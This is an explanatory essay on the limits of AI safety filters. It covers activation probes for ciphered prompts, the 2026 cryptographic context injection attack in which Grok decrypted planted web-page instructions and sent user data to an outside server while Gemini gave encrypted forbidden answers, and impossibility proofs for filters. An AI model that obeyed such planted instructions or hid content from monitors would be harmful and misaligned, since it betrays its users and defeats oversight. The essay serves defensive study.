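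The paper reports false-positive rates only in charts and describes them as "low to moderate". The last column of the table is an imperfect substitute for those rates. The tests of harmless fine-tunes included some plainly worded harmful prompts, so the accuracy seems to count misses as well as false alarms. If half of the prompts were harmless, an accuracy of 99.6% would mean a false-positive rate of at most 0.8%.

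A bigger gap is that CIFR contains no harmless messages in cipher. The probe could have caught every ciphered prompt by learning to recognise ciphers, as in the example with rice, without lowering its score on the benchmark. The same is true of the two language models, since they were instructed to reject encrypted messages. The protein fine-tunes are a partial check, because questions about proteins can contain long strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and the probe made almost no mistakes on them. Flagging every cipher might be acceptable for a fine-tuning service, since few customers need one, but much less so for a general chatbot, where programmers paste in base64 every day.

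### Why the probe worked on new ciphers

When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on plain text alone, it detected harm poorly in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding a single family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved detection, and each further family helped a little more. They conclude that the probe had learned signs of harm that do not depend on the cipher. But the same pattern would appear if it had instead learned how the model internally represents ciphered text in general.

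They also trained one probe on activations from all the training fine-tunes together, which favours features that survive fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives independent evidence that such features exist. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four open models and applied it unchanged to two later models built from each one. On the main test set, AUC changed by at most 0.03. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

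This happened even though the later training had turned the safe-to-unsafe direction by 17 to 35 degrees. Each prompt's activations are a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and this direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. A linear probe measures only how far a point lies along the direction set by its weights. If the safe-to-unsafe direction turns by 30 degrees, the probe should still keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. For one of the two kinds of later model, the probes kept 88% to 98%, a little more than expected from the angles. Some of the turning was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

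### A hundred directions

The same geometry prevents a probe from detecting some evidence of harm. In the toy example, if all the evidence of harm were in the third number, a harmful request with the activations 0.2, 0.6 and 3.0 would score -1.2, the same as the plain question about rice.

Youstra and colleagues tested how many separate directions carry evidence that a prompt is harmful. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a space of many dimensions, and caution that any one probe may miss harm that lies along directions it doesn't measure.

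The caution is sensible, but the count of 100 directions may overstate how complicated harm is. If the harmful prompts were mostly in cipher and the harmless ones in plain text, the two groups differed in many ways besides harm, and each difference could add several directions to the count. Using several probes would reduce the blind spot only if they measured different signs of harm rather than of encoding.

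### Ordinary prompts

Results from specially fine-tuned models may not carry over to the case where someone types a base64 question into a chatbot. The closest test of that case is *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small neural network on the activations of an ordinary Llama 3.3 model. The network identified harmful prompts with an average accuracy of about 86% in 53 natural languages and 73% in 20 ciphers and encodings. Llama Guard 3 averaged 25% on the same ciphers.

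A text classifier called AegisGuard scored 83% on the ciphers, ten points more than the activation monitor. Most of the test collections contained only harmful prompts, so a filter could score well by flagging anything strange. The scores therefore don't prove that AegisGuard could decode the ciphers, or show which monitor was better at detecting their meaning.

Verma and colleagues also built a version for images, which detected 0.4% of harmful prompts that appeared as pictures of base64 text. They point out that the method may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the input. This failure is less dangerous than a text filter's, since a model can't do much with a request it can't read. The risk is that a model understands enough to give a useful answer but its activations look unlike anything in the monitor's training data.

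Probes can also fail on unencoded text when the wording is unfamiliar. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar collections of prompts often failed on new ones. They trained probes on two collections of harmful prompts, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that CIFR used. The probes caught 16.7% and 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a different collection that supplied CIFR's harmful test questions.

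To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless and kept the phrasing, producing questions such as "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After a language model reworded the questions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful prompts more than their meaning. However, each probe was trained on a single collection of harmful prompts, and more varied data would probably have helped.

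Tsatsos found a milder form of the problem. Probes on four models flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% of those in another, so an operator can't rely on a threshold copied from a published test.

Adding a short instruction after the user's prompt that asks the model to classify the prompt, and reading the activations at that instruction, can improve a probe with little extra computation. The software then discards the instruction, so the answer doesn't change. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* on datasets that the probe had not seen in training. It raised the average AUC by up to about four percentage points, but by very little in a model that already did well. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well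 as "malicious" and "benign", so the request to classify seems to matter more than the category names.

### Probes in use

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that long prompts were particularly difficult. A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 3 and the rest score -1, the average is -0.92 and the prompt passes. Their new designs use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches instead, so a long harmless text can't dilute the score of a harmful passage.

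The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic also has a probe as its first stage. In both systems, the probe may pass an encoded prompt to a classifier that reads text, and that classifier can't judge the prompt properly if it can't decode it. Google's second stage was the same model that the probes were guarding, so it should have been able to read any encoding that model could, but a smaller classifier might not.

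Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe on it. A company that uses another firm's closed model over the internet receives only text, so it has to rely on that firm's monitor or on filters of its own.

CIFR's results also come from a single model released in 2024. Youstra and colleagues dropped two stronger ciphers from the benchmark because the fine-tuned model could not use them to write harmful answers, and they expect later models to use more complicated ones. They did not test attackers who know about the probe and train the model to avoid it. Kramár and colleagues report that their own methods did little to stop attackers who adapt.

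Some covert channels need no harmful text. A customer could train a model so that its choice between two harmless phrasings carries a hidden answer. The CIFR probe was not trained on such cases, and Youstra and colleagues left to later work the question of whether it would detect them.

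## Encrypted instructions that got past Grok's and Gemini's filters in 2026

A monitor that reads activations can cover any encoding that the model decodes itself. But many AI assistants can write and run programs, which can decrypt text that the model can't. The activations don't contain the text's meaning until the program returns its result.

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described an attack that exploits this gap. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* outlines it. An attacker puts encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. The AI company's filter reads the page as fixed text, finds nothing harmful and lets it through. The assistant then runs a program to decrypt the instructions and follows them. Adversa, whose lead researcher is Rony Utevsky, calls it "cryptographic context injection".

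### What the two assistants did

Adversa demonstrated the attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. Grok then sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt they had written in that conversation to an outside server. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026), the user clicked nothing and saw no warning. The press reports mention no real victims.

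The researchers themselves sent Google's Gemini encrypted requests for forbidden content. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026), Gemini wrote several paragraphs of material that its filters normally suppress, such as instructions for an incendiary weapon. It encrypted its answers, so the filter on them could not read them either.

Adversa reported the Grok flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and tried again on 4 and 10 August. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers received no reply, but The Register was told that xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix. The attack still worked on 19 August, and no report of a fix seems to have appeared since. SpaceX did not respond to The Register. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who had a similar experience in 2024, answering xAI's questions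 about data leaks for weeks before the company closed every issue as "Informational".

Adversa did not notify Google, whose programme for reporting flaws excludes jailbreaks. The attack nevertheless worked much less often on Gemini by August. Malwarebytes credits Gemini with improvements, but Utevsky did not know whether new filters, a new model version or both caused the drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Google addressed this method.

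### A cipher with its key attached

Base64 has no key, but what an encrypted text decrypts to depends on one. In one simple cipher, the key is a row of numbers, each of which tells the sender how many places to move a letter along the alphabet. The reader moves the letters back:

```
encrypted    E   S   I   B   I
key 1        3   1   4   1   5
plain        b   r   e   a   d

encrypted    E   S   I   B   I
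key 2       12  18  23   1   5
plain        s   a   l   a   d
```

Without the key, ESIBI could be "bread", "salad" or any other five-letter word. Modern ciphers use a short key for a long text, so a filter could in theory try every key, but there are far too many.

In Adversa's demonstration, the key was in plain view, but the filter could not do the calculation needed to decrypt the text. Modern decryption takes a long series of exact steps, which Utevsky says "no content classifier does at inspection time". Grok's model could not do them unaided either, but it could run a program. Llama Guard had been unable to read ciphers, but the problem here was that the filter had no tool for running programs, and even a more capable classifier would have failed without one.

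Giving the filter the same tool would create a new risk. To find out what an unknown page contained, the filter would have to run the page's calculations before anyone had judged whether the page was safe.

### A user's request and a stranger's instructions

Both demonstrations disguised the instructions in the same way, but the Gemini user wanted the forbidden answer, while the Grok user wanted a summary and was the victim. The Grok case was an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file for an assistant to find.

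A classifier trained to recognise dangerous subjects can miss planted instructions even in plain English. The instruction "Add the user's name to this web address" involves no dangerous subject, and a programmer might reasonably give it when testing a website. It is harmful on a stranger's page because the stranger has no right to give it. To catch it, a filter has to check where the text came from as well as its content.

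Decryption can hide where instructions came from. Grok received the instructions as the output of a program it had run itself, and Utevsky argues that such text gains a credibility it would never have if someone pasted it into the prompt. That is plausible, but none of the three press reports compares the encrypted page with the same instructions in plain text, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success came from this credibility and how much from getting past the filter.

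### The Bagle worms of 2004

Email filters had faced a similar problem 22 years earlier. Bagle, a program that spread by emailing copies of itself, first appeared on 18 January 2004, according to Tech Monitor (2004). On 29 January, a member of a security mailing list predicted a virus that would lock itself in a zip archive with a random password and give the victim the password. In the same message, quoted in Coric (2004), the member called a complete block on zip files "a very, very sharp double-edged knife".

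By 1 March the prediction had come true. Kibler's *Password protected Bagle.F* (2004) warned MIMEDefang's users that Bagle was spreading in password-protected archives, with the password in the message. Each copy had a different password, so the archives also differed and scanners could not recognise them by a fixed pattern. Within hours of one version's appearance, staff at many large companies noticed infected archives getting past their mail gateways. LinuxSecurity's *Gateway AV Scanners Caught By Surprise* explains that the scanners could not scan an archive without its password.

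Bagle needed a person to open the attachment and type in the password, which gave the recipient two chances to become suspicious, whereas Grok carried out the equivalent steps itself.

Several companies programmed their scanners to find the password. Bitdefender's *Computer virus, invisible to most AV products* (2004) announced such a program on 2 March, and Kaspersky, Sophos and Network Box soon had their own. According to CRN's *Updates Protect Against New Bagle Worms' Encrypted Tactics*, the scanner detects an encrypted archive, searches the email for a password, unpacks the archive and checks the contents. Bagle.N then showed the password in a picture, which the recipient could read but a scanner that searched only the text could not.

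Scanners still look for passwords in this way, which somewhat reduces privacy. In TechRadar's *Microsoft is searching within your secure folders for malware*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont describes how Microsoft's cloud services find a password in an email and use it to open the attached archive. Another researcher complained that this makes malware researchers' jobs harder.

Google's Chrome browser asks the user for the password instead. Google (2024) notes that attackers often put the password on the page that offers the download, much as the key was on the page in Adversa's demonstration. In Enhanced Protection mode, Chrome sends the suspicious archive and its password to Google, which deletes both soon after the scan. In the standard mode, both stay on the user's computer and Chrome sends only metadata about the contents. This is more private but catches only malware that Google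 has already seen.

Other administrators blocked the archives. Edwards (2004), writing from Glasgow University in *Encrypted Viruii*, said many sites had let through attachments they could not scan because these were probably harmless, but might now have to stop. In the same discussion, Flavell (2004) reported blocking all password-protected zip files: "A pity, but couldn't see any alternative."

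Some universities went further. Columbia refused all mail with zip files and had "amazingly few complaints" from 50,000 users (Brennan, 2004, *survey*). *New computer virus prompts campus to block problematic attachments* (Donahue, 2004) reports that the University of California, Santa Cruz removed every zip attachment and later two other archive types. The university's security manager acknowledged that this caused problems for people who shared files, and suggested that senders rename their archives with an ending like .txt, which could get past the block because it went by file name.

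Kibler thought most organisations could not block all zip files. By August, *blocking .ZIP attachments* (Koontz, 2004) described a college that scanned archives and blocked only those its scanner could not open. This narrower rule loses less mail and works wherever the sender puts the password.

### Scanning after each step

The Register's *Virus writers in malicious code hide-and-seek* (2004) pointed out that virus scanners on users' computers could still stop Bagle when someone unzipped it, if they had the latest virus signatures. The AI equivalent is to scan text again whenever a program or other tool returns it to the model. The hidden instructions sent to Grok were readable at that point, so a text classifier could have examined them, and an activation probe would have had something to detect.

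The company also has to scan what the model passes to its tools. Gemini's forbidden answer must have existed in plain language before a program encrypted it, so a filter that checked only the final reply was too late to catch it. Utevsky adds that an attacker might split an instruction into pieces that each look harmless, though Adversa has not demonstrated this. To catch such an attack, the scanner would have to read each result together with the earlier ones, as Anthropic's exchange classifier reads an answer together with its prompt.

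Llama Guard 2 reportedly takes 255 milliseconds per check, so scanning at every step would add about five seconds to a task with 20 tool steps. Email has a similar trade-off. The deeper attachment scan described in Google's *Gmail Security Sandbox overview* can delay a message by a few minutes, and it is off by default.

False alarms also accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless texts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 - (1 - f)²⁰. With Reflex-Guard's 5.4%, and with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final system refused, this gives:

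```
1 - (1 - 0.054)^20   = 0.67
1 - (1 - 0.0005)^20  = 0.01
```

A filter with the first rate would interrupt two-thirds of harmless 20-step tasks, while one with the second would interrupt about one in a hundred. In practice, mistakes are probably not independent, since one odd document can set off several checks. Even so, a rate that is tolerable for single prompts may be far too high for an assistant that works in many steps.

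### Pages as data, not commands

Filters would matter less if assistants never obeyed text from a web page. An assistant that summarises a page should treat everything on it as material to summarise, including sentences that look like orders. Models can't reliably tell such material from real instructions, and Malwarebytes reports that experts warn the problem may never go away. The Register notes that leading models have become better at resisting planted instructions.

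The software around the model can enforce part of the rule. It can identify which text came from the web and could label both that text and anything a program computes from it, so decrypted instructions would still count as part of the page. Adversa's main criticism of Grok was that text from an untrusted page could trigger a tool with internet access. With such labels, the software could ask for the user's approval before running the tool.

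People often want an assistant to act on what it reads, for example by following the installation guide on a software maker's website. Requiring approval for every such action interrupts users, who may get into the habit of agreeing without looking.

### Limits on where data can go

Gemini was safe from the data theft because its programs have no access to outside websites. In Utevsky's words, the method was "useful only to sneak bad questions and answers past guardrails". Blocking access to outside websites prevents this kind of theft even if every filter misses the instructions and the model obeys them, but it doesn't stop the model from giving a forbidden answer to the user who asked for it.

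A limit on which sites an assistant may contact has to cover reading pages as well as uploading data, because requesting a page also sends its address, which can contain data. An assistant restricted to approved sites is much less useful for research, and someone has to maintain the list.

A company can also give the assistant less user data to leak. According to Willison, Grok's system prompt, the text that xAI places before the conversation, started with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. Leaving these out would make answers less tailored to the user. The conversation would still be exposed, because the model can't reply without it.

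### Refusing what no filter can read

An assistant that rejected every page containing text its filter can't read would block much of the web. Encrypted text looks like random characters, and so do the access tokens, commit hashes and compressed images in ordinary web pages.

Email providers have been reluctant to accept even a much smaller loss. In July 2022, Microsoft's attachment scanner delivered encrypted files unscanned and without a warning, according to documentation quoted in Dan_Snape's *Safe attachments and encrypted or password protected attachments* (2022). Microsoft's later notice, *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection*, describes a quarantine for such messages that administrators must turn on. Recipients can release a message by supplying the password, and Microsoft then opens the file in isolation to test it. Gmail's default for business customers is to deliver encrypted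 attachments from unfamiliar senders with a warning, according to Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection*.

A narrower rule can use what encryption leaves visible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *EXE/ZIP e-mail viruses (editorial)* pointed out that an encrypted zip archive does not hide its file names, so a scanner can tell without the password that the archive contains a program. Similarly, software can detect that an assistant is about to decrypt something from a web page, even if no filter can read it. Summarizing a page hardly ever requires decryption, and Malwarebytes advises users to be suspicious when an AI tool asks to decrypt something during an ordinary task.

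Blocking decryption during summaries would have stopped the Grok demonstration with little inconvenience to people who want summaries. It would not have stopped the Gemini demonstration, in which the user asked for the decryption. A programmer testing encryption software might make the same request, and to serve that programmer, the company has to allow the decryption and scan the result before the model acts on it.

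## Proofs that no filter can catch everything

Every filter described so far missed something, and its makers could usually suggest a fix, such as a better decoder, more training data or another scan. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no series of fixes can produce a perfect detector of computer viruses. Researchers have since proved related results about the filters around AI models.

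### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, treats a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. Suppose that a perfect detector D exists, which examines any program and always returns the right verdict. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

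```
D's verdict on P     what P does next      what P therefore is
virus                infects nothing       not a virus
not a virus          infects a program     a virus
```

Both verdicts are wrong, so D can't exist.

The proof defeats one detector at a time, so a different scanner might recognise P by something as simple as its first line. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that gets around it. The contradiction also disappears if D may return "don't know". A mail gateway that fails closed uses this option, though it also holds back some harmless programs.

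Cohen suggested accepting detectors that flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses, because they could still catch a large number of viruses. Antivirus software makes both kinds of error, but in 2004 it could still stop the Bagle worm on users' computers after mail gateways had let it through. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that the sensible response is to look for methods that work well in practice.

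### When any text could be a code

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to chatbots. They define a filter as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as "I am unable to answer". Their proofs concern rules about meaning. A rule about form, such as a list of banned words, is easy to check exactly.

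Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 that generalises the problem Cohen ran into. No algorithm can read the text of any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Chatbots write programs, so no filter can block every program that behaves harmfully and pass all the others. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited.

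They therefore give a second argument, for answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if the recipient can reverse it, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

The simple cipher that turned "bread" into ESIBI shows why this is a problem. The reader moves each letter back by the number in the key:

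```
answer    s    a    l    a    d
key      17    9    7    0    0
plain     b    r    e    a    d
```

With this key, the innocent answer "salad" stands for "bread", and every other five-letter word has a key that makes it stand for "bread" too. A filter that must never pass a disguised "bread" would have to block every five-letter word. Glukhov and colleagues prove the general version, in which the permitted set must contain either every text or none.

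The assumption about the model looked generous in 2023, when chatbots often made mistakes in exact calculations, but it is less so now that they can run programs, as in Adversa's demonstration. The assumption about the filter is easier to challenge. If the user has to describe the transformation to the model, a filter that reads the prompt can read the description too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result for outputs would not apply to a filter that reads the prompt and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also did not consider filters that read a model's internal states.

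The definition of forbidden text is also very strict. It requires a filter to block "salad" because someone might hold a key that turns it into "bread", even if no one does. A company is more likely to care how often users actually obtain bread recipes.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the matter as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring instead of relying on a better classifier. They add that a person may be able to build forbidden material from several answers that are each harmless. No filter that judges one answer at a time can prevent this, although the person must already know how the pieces fit together.

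### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study the gap in computing power between a filter and the model it guards in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They treat the model as an algorithm that takes a prompt and the answer so far, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Some prompts make the model produce harmful answers.

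The filter is a separate program that accepts or rejects each prompt. Its developers may train it on examples and by querying the model, but the filter can't inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The filter must run much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Sealing a message in one is quick, but opening it takes a long series of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors are hardly faster than one. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have several candidates, the oldest from 1996.

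Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that work on it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. A message can be locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the model can read the message while the filter can't distinguish it from random data. The rest of the proof shows that the harmful prompts need not look unusual, so the filter can't reject them without also rejecting harmless ones.

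Base64 does not meet these conditions, because even a very small filter can decode it. The theorem applies to text that takes a lot of computation to decode, whether or not the filter's developers know the encoding method.

### How large the gap must be

If the model runs for about t steps per token, the theorem excludes prompt filters that run for far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. Ball and colleagues do not say which number. If it were one half, the comparison for a model that takes a million steps would be:

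```
model                           t           1,000,000 steps
limit in the theorem            t^(1/2)         1,000 steps
filter with 1% of the budget    t/100          10,000 steps
```

The theorem would rule out filters that run for far fewer than 1,000 steps, but not the one with 1% of the model's budget. These numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem concerns what happens as t grows. Still, a fixed share of t, such as 1%, eventually exceeds t^ε for any ε below 1.

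The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". The formal theorem establishes less than that, although cryptographers believe that opening the 1996 puzzle takes time proportional to t, which would support a similar result for stronger filters.

Ball and colleagues note that the filter Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, is far smaller than models such as GPT-5.

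### A filter as strong as the model

The time-lock theorem leaves open whether a filter as strong as the model could catch every harmful prompt. Greg Gluch, who co-wrote the paper, discussed this case in a lecture at MIT in April 2026. According to the lecture notes, *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a company with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. The filter would need its own safeguards, since prompts designed to fool it might also exist.

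The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a model that is bad at refusing can still be good at judging. GPT-4o, for example, stopped most harmful decryptions when Maskey and colleagues asked it to examine its own answers. Running a second copy of the model as a judge would roughly double the cost, but it would remove the gap in computing power that the theorem depends on. The second point is sound, because a filter with as much computing power as the model can read a prompt but may still misjudge it.

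Two other theorems in the 2025 paper cover prompt filters stronger than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages only the model can read. In both cases, no filter without the secret key can identify the harmful prompts in a feasible amount of time. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions than before, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. An ordinary chatbot has no such key, though a customer who fine-tunes a model can teach it a private cipher, as in the CIFR benchmark.

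Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read the prompt and the answer together, including filters that run longer than the model. Here, the harm of an answer depends on a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far more computation than either can do. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

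That condition matters for a filter against bread recipes, since most recipes are obvious once they are in plain language. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a paper from March 2026, restates this proof in a broader framework. The paper says the proof constructs a new model together with a new standard of harm, under which previously harmless exchanges can count as harmful. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter must fail to enforce the particular rule a company wants.

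All of these theorems concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't cover activation probes, which read the model's internal activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and that government auditors should have it. Their proofs don't show that such access is enough, and probes have failed on prompts with unfamiliar wording.

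### From existence to risk

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any current or future filter-based system. Marinov and Fitzgerald are more careful, pointing out that the proof constructs a new, malicious model around an honest one and does not show that an honestly trained model already in use has the same weakness.

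Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but give two reasons to take the proof seriously. First, an outsider who requires a filter for every model, without seeing inside any, needs the filter to work even on the worst model. Second, cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The first reason is strong where the developer or a customer might have tampered with the model. The second shows only that theoretical weaknesses sometimes matter, since nobody counts the ones that never led to an attack.

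Experiments inspired by the theorem provide little evidence about the theorem itself. Ball and colleagues found that simple ciphers usually helped harmful prompts get past two small filters, and a related study in October 2025 reported successful attacks on commercial chatbots. Neither study needed a real time-lock puzzle. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Jaiden Fairoze, the October study's lead author, told Quanta Magazine. A filter with a suitable decoder could have read such prompts, so these results show a weakness in current filters that developers can reduce.

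The theorem also concerns a filter that checks the prompt once, before the model starts. If a model uses a program to open a puzzle, software can scan the result before the model acts on it. An operator can also limit how long such programs run, which reduces the model's advantage over the filter.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) explain what proofs like Cohen's do and do not establish. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

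If answers have a maximum length, however, a perfect filter always exists, because in principle it could be a list of every forbidden answer. Making that list is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ answers of just ten tokens, and someone would have to judge each one. Glukhov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about answers of limited length because they count a text as forbidden if its recipient can decode it into something forbidden, whereas Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden texts.

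A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any given pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. No general method exists for building such filters, but the proof means that undecidability alone does not impose a minimum error rate.

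An average can hide the cases that matter, because attackers look for the mistakes. Suppose that a chatbot gets 10 million requests, that one in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and that half of these attackers get a forbidden answer past the filter:

```
10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 attacks
100 × 1/2              = 50 forbidden answers
50 / 10,000,000        = 0.0005% of requests
```

The filter fails on very few requests but stops only half of the attacks. Only tests, such as Anthropic's red-teaming of its classifiers, can show how often attackers succeed.

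*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) measured how often harmful answers occurred when filters could make 1, 4, 16 or 64 calls to a model for each prompt. The rate fell up to 16 calls and then levelled off above zero. The paper treats this as evidence that limited filtering always leaves some harm, but it might equally mean that the filters tested had blind spots that extra calls did not remove.

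Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce a certain kind of content. They also note that software can enforce a rule exactly if the rule forbids a specific action and the software can monitor and stop every action, because it then doesn't have to interpret the text that led to the action. The block on outside websites that protected Gemini's users from data theft is such a rule.
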